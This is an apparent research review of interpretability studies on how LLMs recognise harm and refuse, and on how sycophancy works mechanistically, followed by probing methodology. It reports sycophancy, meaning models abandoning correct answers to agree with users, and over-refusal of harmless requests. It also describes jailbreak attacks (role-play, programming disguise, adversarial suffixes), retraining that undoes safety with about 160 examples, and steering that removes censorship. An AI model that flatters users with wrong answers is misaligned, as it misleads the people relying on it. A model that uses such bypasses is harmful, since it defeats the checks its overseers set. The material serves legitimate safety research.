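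That conclusion may be too strong. By this stage the reply already contains harmful words, which the model processes like any other input. Since models without safety training can also separate harmful from harmless requests, they might well give a similar reading on the same reply. A high reading therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the request's purpose before it began to answer. Chua and colleagues also took the reading for each type of prompt at the token where it was highest, so the result shows that harm is detectable at some point in the reply, which may be too late to prevent it.

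Whether the model recognised the harm in the request or only in its own words matters little for monitoring, because a probe that detects harm during the reply can trigger a stop in either case.

### Training both signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used these results to design a training method, HARC, that links recognition to refusal. On a harmful request, the training penalises the model if either signal is too low:

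harmful loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction. Its counterpart p_ref does the same for the refusal direction at the template's last token, and m is a target level. On a harmless request, the training penalises either signal for being above zero:

harmless loss = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

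Suppose m is 0.5 and a role-play attack gives p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = −0.2. The loss is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and most of it comes from the missing refusal signal. The two signals are linked because both are trained on the same requests, since no term in the formula rewards them for rising together.

The method applies the same losses to the reply, using the reply's own directions. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original word predictions on harmless ones. Each pair in the table lists Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second. The first column averages four types of attack, including the programming disguise.

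| Training | Attack success, average | Attack success, programming disguise | Over-refusal, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0%, 63.2% | 35.0%, 41.7% | 10.9%, 9.1% | 66.8%, 71.4% |
| Refusal examples only | 15.7%, 25.7% | 45.5%, 50.5% | 23.9%, 33.9% | 64.7%, 63.0% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 6.7%, 32.4% | 15.7%, 39.7% | 48.8%, 16.5% | 64.5%, 70.3% |
| HARC | 9.2%, 13.3% | 29.0%, 34.0% | 3.5%, 2.6% | 67.0%, 71.7% |
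| HARC with DPO | 1.5%, 26.0% | 6.0%, 19.0% | 10.0%, 5.7% | 66.0%, 71.1% |

HARC cut harmful answers by more than three-quarters in both models and also reduced unnecessary refusals. Its main advantage over ordinary refusal training is that it causes fewer unnecessary refusals. Ordinary refusal training did about as well against paraphrased requests in Llama, with an attack success rate of 4.7% compared with HARC's 6.0%. The two methods used the same training examples, but HARC adds both the coupling losses and a term that preserves predictions on harmless requests, so this comparison can't show which addition prevents the unnecessary refusals.

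The programming disguise remained the hardest attack for HARC. Chua and colleagues explain this by arguing that the losses give almost no training signal when an activation is at right angles to both directions. The formula implies otherwise. For an activation h with cosine similarity p to a direction, the gradient of p with respect to h has length

√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

which is largest when p is zero. Chua and colleagues' discussion of the method's limits offers a more convincing reason, which is that HARC strengthens recognition that already exists and doesn't create it. If the model represents a disguised request as harmless, what it has learned to do with harmful ones won't apply.

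The repair is also easy to undo. An attacker who can retrain the model needs about 160 harmful examples to do so. Chua and colleagues have not tested the repair against attackers who know how it works.

### When the model skips layers

Li and Harris (2026) give more direct evidence about how a model goes from recognising harm to refusing. In *SafeDepth*, they examined a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by letting each token skip some of the upper 16 of the model's 32 layers. On disguised and plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the full model gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time and the layer-skipping version 41.7%.

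The loss happened mostly while the model was reading the prompt. Running all the layers at that stage, and skipping them only during the reply, reduced harmful answers to 9.6%. Doing the reverse reduced them only to 36.4%. (Running all layers for the prompt alone also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%, so part of the gain was general caution. Running them throughout gave 7.6% harmful answers and 7.2% unnecessary refusals.)

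The model already recognised harmful requests in layers before those it could skip. At layer 16, a probe on the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful. Li and Harris don't report how many of the 200 received harmful answers in total, so the share of failures in which the model had recognised the harm is unknown.

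They also kept the request the same and changed only whether a single later layer ran while the model read the prompt. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a previously skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. In 170 other cases, changing one layer left the refusal in place. Layer 16 comes before the changed layer, so its activation for the prompt was the same either way, and the seven changed responses were due to the later layer.

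In another experiment, Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced the layer-16 activation at its last token with the one from a matched harmful request. The model began by writing that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repairs anyway. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce this opening. This is only one example, but it suggests that the layer-16 activation can push later layers towards refusal wording without changing the model's interpretation of the task.

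### Which step fails?

Some of these failures lose recognition, and others lose the step from recognition to refusal:

| Why the model complies | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless data | Mostly intact | Weaker |
| Suffix found by automated search | Mostly intact | Low |
| Role-play (Llama) | High | Low |
| Paraphrase (Llama) | Low | High |
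| Programming disguise | Low | Low |
| Skipped layers | Readable at layer 20 in 62 of 200 prompts | Not measured separately |

Further training, the suffix, role-play and skipped layers mainly break the link between recognising harm and refusing. A monitor that detects harmfulness from the request could still catch many of these cases if someone resets its threshold for the kind of requests it will see. The model seems most likely to miss the harm when the request is disguised as programming, so a monitor would have to read the reply as well in those cases.

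Strictly, suppression requires part of the model to lower a signal that was already there, and a broken link to refusal does not always involve this. With the suffix, the heads that normally supply the refusal signal were attending elsewhere. With skipped layers, some of the computation that produces refusals never ran. Nobody has yet identified which components are responsible when further training breaks the link. Cao and colleagues found the largest loss of separation in the output of the MLP blocks, which, according to Weng and colleagues, add most of the refusal evidence in ordinary chat models. The retrained models may therefore not produce a refusal signal at the template's last token, in which case there would be no suppressing component to switch off.

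## Are true answers and withheld facts suppressed in the same way?

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model answers a question correctly, then gives a wrong answer after a user or another model proposes it. In many of the models that complied with harmful requests, a probe could still detect the harm. A sycophantic model may similarly compute the right answer and then override it, or it may never retrieve the right answer.

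The two accounts make different predictions. If something overrides the right answer, that answer should lead at some layer and lose its lead later. If retrieval goes wrong, the right answer never leads, and the cause lies earlier in the network. Several teams have tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, so their results can be compared almost layer by layer.

### Evidence for a late override

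Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. Seven models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or a beginner made almost no difference. The models couldn't have answered some of the questions anyway, so part of this agreement didn't involve overriding a right answer.

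To see where the preference changed, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and rescaled the scores of the four options:

decision score of x = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In the first ten layers of Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's stood out. The runs with and without a user opinion separated at layers 16 to 19. The right answer rose when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer rose instead and was clearly ahead from about layer 19.

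Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they note that when the prompt contains an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer. This fits failed retrieval better than an override.

Their patching experiment doesn't settle the matter. Copying activations from the plain run into the run with an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and patching in the reverse direction induced it. But they patched at layer 32, the last layer, where the answer is practically complete, so the experiment can't show where the wrong answer came from.

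In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) makes a stronger case for overriding, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads first by how much their output differed between prompts in which the user held a wrong belief and prompts in which the user held a correct one, then by how much it differed between false and true statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

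Pandey then zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma. The model's rate of agreement with wrong beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed (69% to 70%). Zeroing other heads with outputs of similar size had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing. The shared heads therefore help Gemma contradict users, and general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise in agreement.

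Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The intact model contradicted the user 72% of the time, and ablating the heads turned many of those corrections into agreement. This shows that the heads contribute to the model's corrections, but not that they were signalling an error in the 28% of cases where the model gave in.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare runs that ended in agreement with runs that ended in a correction. In Gemma, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 and fell to 8.9 at the last layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model reaches the right reply midway and overrides it later. But the gap measures only the difference between the groups, not which reply either group favoured, so it could shrink this way even if the agreeing runs favoured the wrong reply at both layers. For example, it would fall from 20 to 9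 if the correcting runs favoured the right reply by 12 at layer 19 and by 5 at the last layer, while the agreeing runs favoured the wrong reply by 8 and then by 4. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap had no peak in the middle layers.

The ablation result also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong belief, zeroing the shared heads *lowered* agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on true-or-false judgements stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect on sycophancy than doing the same to random heads.

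A comparison of two versions of that 70B model suggests that the error signal may help it resist the user. Llama 3.3 has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 but updated chat training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1. The two rankings still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 in the older model. When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the activations, agreement rose by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. Pandey thinks training masks the circuit behind sycophancy. Another reading is that the newer model depends more on the error signal to resist the user.

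### Where the opinion enters

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, locate the change well before the last layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it could answer with more than 80% confidence. One asks what Kant considered the only thing good without qualification (a good will). They added responses from three other models, all giving the same wrong option, and a closing line stating that all three agreed. This lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764.

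They next patched the activation just before the answer letter, copying it from the plain run into the pressured run at one layer at a time:

| Layer patched | Gain in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| 18 or later | About 0.74 |

After a patch at layer 18, the remaining layers could still attend to the three wrong responses, but the wrong answer didn't return. This rules out a later head, for example at layer 25, that attends to those responses and overrides the answer. It doesn't rule out a late component that responds to something already present in the last token, since the patch would also remove whatever it responds to. Between layers 14 and 18, the effect came from attention. Patching only the attention output at layer 17 gained 0.547, while patching only the MLP output gained nothing.

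The three responses came after the question and its options in the prompt, so the activations on the question and options were the same with and without pressure. Whatever the model had worked out while reading the options was still intact, and the failure must lie in what later tokens retrieved from it.

The window could contain two separate events, the arrival of the wrong opinion and the retrieval of an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated them with a control. They used science questions that the model answered correctly, even after they swapped the options around, but got wrong when the user endorsed a particular wrong option. Each question had three versions:

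- The plain version contained only the question and its options, and the model chose D, helium.
- The opinion version added "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switched to B, hydrogen.
- The relabelled version contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the two options, so the model chose B because B now stood for helium.

The letter changes in both of the altered versions, but only one of them involves an opinion. Chen and colleagues patched the last token's activation from the plain version into each altered version and measured

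recovery = (lead after patching − lead in the altered version) / (lead in the plain version − lead in the altered version)

where the lead is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. If the lead is 4 in the plain version, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

In the relabelled version, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so Llama starts to retrieve an answer at that layer. In the opinion version, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion reached the last token several layers before any answer did.

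Chen and colleagues conclude that a user's stated opinion reaches the last token's activations early and then "biases subsequent answer retrieval". On this account, the model retrieves the user's answer instead of the right one, so there is no retrieved right answer to override. They report consistent mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where retrieval starts at layers 18 and 28 respectively.

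This account also helps explain the results of the other two studies of Llama. Most of the gain that Kumarappan and Mujoo measured was already available at layer 16, just before retrieval starts. The turn that Wang and colleagues saw near layer 19 is probably where the result of retrieval becomes visible, since the logit lens can't detect an opinion until the model has converted it into an answer letter.

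One measurement still suggests a late change. When a single insistent user pressed Llama on humanities questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the wrong answer overtook the right one on the logit lens only at layer 27, compared with layer 16 on calculation-heavy questions. Fewer than half of the humanities answers flipped, so the average over all humanities questions could cross late even if individual answers flipped early. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran the patching test for this kind of pressure only on the calculation-heavy questions, where patching at layer 18 had the greatest effect, so a late override on humanities questions remains possible.

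### What the opinion heads carry

Chen and colleagues traced the early signal to a few attention heads. In Llama, they replaced the outputs of four of these heads with the outputs from the plain version, and the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because they had selected only questions on which the model's answer flips. A probe could read the user's answer from these heads' outputs, but not the right answer. Zeroing just one of the heads raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy without pressure by at most 6.

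The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice more than the answer itself. To test this, Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Outputs from the later retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the new context. Outputs from the opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, which fits the pointer interpretation because the new context lacks the text that the pointer refers to.

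In another test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before, so the heads don't simply copy a letter, either.

Chen and colleagues suspect that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness instead of the user's opinion, since Pandey found them by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones. Both kinds of head could exist, with some bringing in what the user believes and others helping the model object when the belief is false.

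### A probe that scores below chance

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe at each layer to predict the right letter. They fitted the probes on plain runs and applied them unchanged to runs under pressure. With four options, a probe that has lost its signal should be right about 25% of the time. At the last layer, the results were:

| Pressure on the model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed responses, poorly argued | 88.5% |
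| Three unnamed responses, well argued | 63.0% |
| Three named models, with a line stating that they agree | 18.75% |
| The same, formatted as the model's own earlier turns | 1.5% |

An accuracy of 18.75% means 75 right answers out of 400, nearly three standard deviations below the roughly 100 expected from guessing. An accuracy of 1.5% means six right answers, and a probe without information can't be wrong so consistently. On the Kant question, the probe chose the wrong option, "right action", with 81% confidence.

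Kumarappan and Mujoo call this *substitution*, because the signal is not just lost and the readout now points to another answer. Lampinen and colleagues produced a different effect, reversal, by declaring opposite day. The two would look the same in a true-or-false task. With four options they differ, because a reversed signal would only count against the right answer, without favouring a particular wrong one as substitution does.

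The right answer may still be in the activations when the probe fails under pressure. The model answered every question correctly in the plain runs, so the right letter was always the one it was about to write. A probe fitted just before that letter may therefore have learned to predict what the model writes next rather than which answer is correct. Its failure under pressure would then only confirm that the model is about to write the wrong letter. A new probe, fitted on pressured runs to predict the right letter, could test whether that information is still present alongside the wrong answer.

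The headline rates in this study have a related limitation, because they describe the model's activations rather than the text it wrote. Kumarappan and Mujoo count an answer as flipped if the activation at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one. By that measure, 75.75% of answers flipped under pressure from three named models, and 97.75% flipped when the same responses appeared as the model's own turns.

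### Why they still call it suppression

Substitution describes the readout. For the mechanism behind it, Kumarappan and Mujoo prefer the word suppression, because of an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that breaks an activation down into features. They found the 100 features at layer 19 that changed most under pressure. On 50 questions, they then reset these features to their average values from plain runs and measured the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points:

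| Features reset | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that pressure had raised | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Only those that pressure had lowered | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Turning the features that pressure had lowered back up made the wrong answer much less likely, while turning down the features it had raised had almost no effect. Many of the lowered features are normally active on humanities questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure works mainly by suppressing the features of ordinary reasoning rather than by activating a separate sycophancy circuit.

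The right answer, however, gained only 3.5 of the 21.9 points that the wrong answer lost, and most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. Even if pressure had been suppressing the right answer, this experiment could hardly have restored it. The reset values are averages over many questions with different right letters, so they contain almost no information about which letter is right for a given question.

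The experiment also compares two runs, one with pressure and one without, and certain features are weaker in the run with pressure. This may not be suppression in the strict sense, which requires a signal to form and then drop within the same run, because under pressure these features may never have reached their usual strength. The experiment does establish that their weakness contributes to the wrong answer.

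The results of a further experiment fit biased retrieval better than suppression of the right answer. When one of the three models argued for the right option, the flip rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. Stating the right answer without an argument had nearly as much effect. Once the prompt contains support for both options, the opinion signal no longer points only to the wrong one.

### Does chat training cause it?

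A common explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chat models on people's ratings and may reward agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared chat models with their base models in four families, under three kinds of pressure. The base models flipped at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the wrong responses appeared as the model's own turns, the base version of Qwen flipped 92.0% of the time and the chat version 37.9%.

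Chen and colleagues also found the mechanism in a base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the chat version of Llama were also among the top ten in the base version, but the chat version's top ten had more than twice as much effect in the chat version as in the base version (0.116 against 0.051 on the recovery scale). The retrieval heads were almost unchanged.

Chat training made models more resistant to pressure in one study and strengthened the heads that carry the opinion in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams applied different kinds of pressure. Training could also strengthen the opinion heads but improve the model's ability to resist the opinion by more.

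### "Are you sure?"

Users can also push back without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues let the model answer correctly, then had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the cases they analysed, the model switched to a wrong answer that nobody had suggested.

The opinion heads don't explain this well. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten when the user named an answer. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer after the pushback. Replacing their outputs with those from the first round moved the model back towards that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer.

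Of the results on sycophancy, this one comes closest to suppression in the strict sense. The model had formed the right answer, since it had already written it, and the experiment implicates specific heads. But it is unclear whether those heads suppress the answer. Restoring a head's first-round output could help because the second-round output makes the right answer less likely, or because the first-round output makes it more likely. The probe shows only that a head's output identifies the answer, not which way the output affects it. Zeroing the heads in the second round would distinguish the two explanations.

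The effect also varies a lot by model. Llama gave up 38.6% of the answers it reliably knew, Mistral 10.7% and Gemma 0.8%. Gemma's 0.8% was only 12 examples, too few to analyse.

### Sycophancy in written reasoning

In a reasoning model, the right answer can lead for several sentences and then lose. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, gave four reasoning models school science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user had shared something personal and then suggested a wrong answer. To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before each sentence and 20 from just after it:

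importance = share of correct answers from before − share of correct answers from after

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a *sycophantic anchor*. In one conversation, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, with a log probability ratio of +5.4. After it wrote a sentence that mentioned the tsunami and leaned towards the user's suggestion, the ratio dropped to −2.4.

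Here the right answer formed and was then displaced through the text, much as a single opening sentence could decide whether R1-8B refused a borderline request. This displacement doesn't require any component that lowers a truth signal.

Duszenko nevertheless proposes that sycophancy involves active suppression of what the model knows, and that this suppression leaves a trace in the activations. The evidence is that probes were better at telling sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences than at telling sentences that committed the model to the right answer from neutral ones. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in R1-8B and 3 to 6 points in the other three models.

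Duszenko presents this as a hypothesis. If it is correct, the asymmetry should grow with the model's confidence in the right answer and appear mainly in the layers that select an answer. Duszenko tested neither prediction and did not remove the supposed suppression to see whether the right answer returns.

The wording of the sentences could explain much of the asymmetry. The word "user" appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. A classifier given only word frequencies did about as well as the activation probe in R1-7B and better than the probe in Falcon-H1R (75.9% against 67.2%). The probe was clearly better in R1-8B (91.9% against 76.7%), but word frequencies miss most of what a sentence means, so its advantage there could come from meaning rather than suppression.

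### Concepts a model is told to avoid

A sycophantic model omits a fact that it was asked for. Telling a model to keep quiet about a fact is different, because the model might not have mentioned it even without the instruction.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati asked Llama-3.1-8B for short descriptions, for example of an arctic environment. In some prompts they also told the model to include a white bear, in some not to mention one, and in some not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They repeated this for 17 concepts, including knives and passwords. The model named the concept in 48.3% of its replies when told to include it, in 10.0% with no instruction, and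 never when told to avoid it.

The concept remained readable in the activations. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged over all tokens, the probe score at layer 1 was 0.16 with no instruction, 0.76 when the model was told to include the concept and 0.79 when it was told to avoid it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear", so a first-layer probe, averaged over tokens that include the instruction, can score highly by detecting those words. The probe scored 0.66 on the indirect ban, which describes the animal without naming it, but any model that understood the description would represent the animal.

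The last token is more informative, because the concept has to reach it through attention. The score at that token in layer 3 was 0.67 with the ban and 0.39 without any instruction, and the difference shrank in deeper layers. Suppression could explain this decrease, but the study doesn't identify a component that causes it. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and leave the causal role of these representations open.

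The replies were also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies to prompts without the ban, with an average rise of 0.012 in the similarity score. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

In most cases there was probably little to suppress. Without any instruction, the model left the concept out of 90% of its replies, so a ban on mentioning white bears usually forbids something the model wasn't going to write. A better test would use only prompts that normally lead the model to name the concept. Researchers could then compare the forbidden word's score at each layer with and without the ban, and look for the component that lowers the score.

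### Facts a model is trained to withhold

Training can also stop a model from discussing a topic. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied censorship in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction in the activations that suppresses the model's reasoning, an effect they call "thought suppression". Steering against this direction can remove the censorship.

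The steering result shows that the direction influences whether the model reasons, but not that the censored facts were already active and suppressed. A model that skips its reasoning may never retrieve those facts. In that case, steering restores the process that retrieves them rather than unblocking an answer the model had already computed.

For some refused questions, linear probes can decode the withheld answer from the model's activations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict answers that chat models normally refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country's population. The probes' predictions correlated at above 0.8 with the answers the same models gave after a jailbreak. Probes trained on base models, which don't refuse, sometimes worked on the chat versions.

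This suggests that some of the information dates from before the model learned to refuse. A model may represent such an association whenever it reads a country's name. The probes therefore don't show that refusing weakens the information, because the model can refuse and still leave it intact. Shrivastava and Holtzman also found that the probes' predictions correlated with the choices models made when they had to compare two countries, so the withheld information may still influence answers to questions that the model doesn't refuse.

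## Does a readable signal mean that the model uses it?

Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes could read answers that chat models refused to give, but this did not show that those answers played any part in the refusals. Most findings about suppressed signals leave a similar gap between what a probe reads and what the model does. An explanation of behaviour that starts from a probe takes four steps:

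1. A probe reads a property, such as harmfulness, from the activations at some token and layer.
2. So the model represents the property there.
3. So the model uses the property there to produce its output.
4. So a fall in the probe's score explains a change in the output.

Only the first step is a measurement. The others are inferences, and each can fail even if everything before it is true.

### Did the probe find the property or work it out?

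A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to sort words into 45 grammatical categories, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, for which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its category. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

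selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

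Selectivity also affects claims about where a model represents something. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Accuracy can therefore drop from one layer to the next because memorising is harder, even though the property is still represented.

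*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same category, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. Most probes for harm or truth classify whole sentences.

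Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a chain of thought will work as a patch. Early positions work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. Anyone who tracks a refusal score along a model's thinking needs a similar control, since the score might change with position regardless of the request.

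Sometimes a probe can reach the answer by elimination. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that models represent the path they don't take in simple symbolic worlds. In one exploratory test, knowing which option the model chose could be enough to determine the other, so a successful probe would have proved little. After Sion removed this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. (Sion points out that this failure doesn't show that the model lacks such representations.)

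Studies of suppressed truth can have the same problem. Suppose researchers train and test a probe only on true-or-false questions that the model got wrong. The right answer is then always the one the model didn't choose, so a probe that detects the model's choice can predict the right answer every time.

### A sum that nothing reads

A property can be perfectly readable and still play no part in the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that demonstrates this. It adds three numbers using three hidden units:

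unit 1 = x + y

unit 2 = x + y + z

unit 3 = z

output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, units 1, 2 and 3 hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs from unit 1 without error, and the third input from unit 3. These readings are consistent with the network adding the first two inputs and then adding the third, but they don't show that it does.

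Activation patching shows that the network does not compute its output by adding units 1 and 3. In a run on 4, 5 and 6, unit 1 holds 9. If the network added the two units, copying that 9 into unit 1 in the run on 2, 3 and 4 would change the output to 9 + 4 = 13. But the output stays at 9, as it would for any other value of unit 1.

The example also applies to suppression. Suppose further training halves the weights in unit 1. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the unit now holds 2.5, and a frozen probe shows that half the signal has gone, but the output is still 9.

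Now suppose that training also halves the weights on x and y in unit 2. The output falls to 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. Setting unit 1 back to 5 leaves the output at 6.5, because the damage is in unit 2. But for every input, the fall in unit 1 equals the error in the output, so a researcher who measured only those two numbers would probably conclude that the lost signal caused the error. The correlation that Cao and colleagues found between a weaker harmfulness signal and more harmful answers could also arise because training damaged two things at once.

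The network does use the sum of x and y, which is part of unit 2, but it doesn't use the copy in unit 1. A claim that a model uses a property therefore needs to specify where in the model.

Geiger and colleagues designed this network by hand, but they found a similar pattern in a trained one. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes could read the relation at nearly every location tested. Patching changed the model's answer in the predicted way at only a few, and most reliably at one token in the fourth layer. Using selectivity instead of accuracy made no real difference, so a good control task doesn't show which copy of the information matters. (Patching can miss copies that matter too. If several locations hold the same information, replacing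 one of them may change nothing.)

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the same problem across layers. In Chameleon-7B, which handles both images and text, a full probe performed at ceiling at every layer, but the causal effect centred on layer 5. A weaker probe that used a single direction narrowed the range to layers 0 to 15 but did not identify layer 5 specifically.

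### Information the task does not need

Trained models also keep information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the models classify the pairs.

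Even so, probes could read tense from models trained on this data about as well as from models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one network, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

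Ravichander and colleagues then trained a network to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* start with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less information about the *c*.

These were small recurrent networks, and the probes were nonlinear, so the figures don't carry over to linear probes on modern chat models. The problem is probably worse in chat models, because they are larger and almost any property helps to predict some text. A model may represent harmfulness because doing so helps it predict the next words of a crime story, whether or not the representation also influences refusals. That would fit Llorente-Saguer's finding that harmful intent is readable in models without any chat training.

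### Taking the information out

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe on BERT's activations and removed the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The toy refusal probe has w = (2, −1). For the activation (2, 0.5), h·w is 3.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the formula subtracts 0.7 × (2, −1) and leaves (0.6, 1.2), whose dot product with w is zero. The later activation, (0.5, 1.0), already had a dot product of zero with w, so it doesn't change. The probe now gives both activations the same score.

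A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict words, compared with about 94% originally. Because removing any direction might reduce accuracy, they also tested the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

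| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
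| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly depended on parts of speech. Removing the 12 part-of-speech types lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them didn't lower accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones lowered accuracy almost as much.

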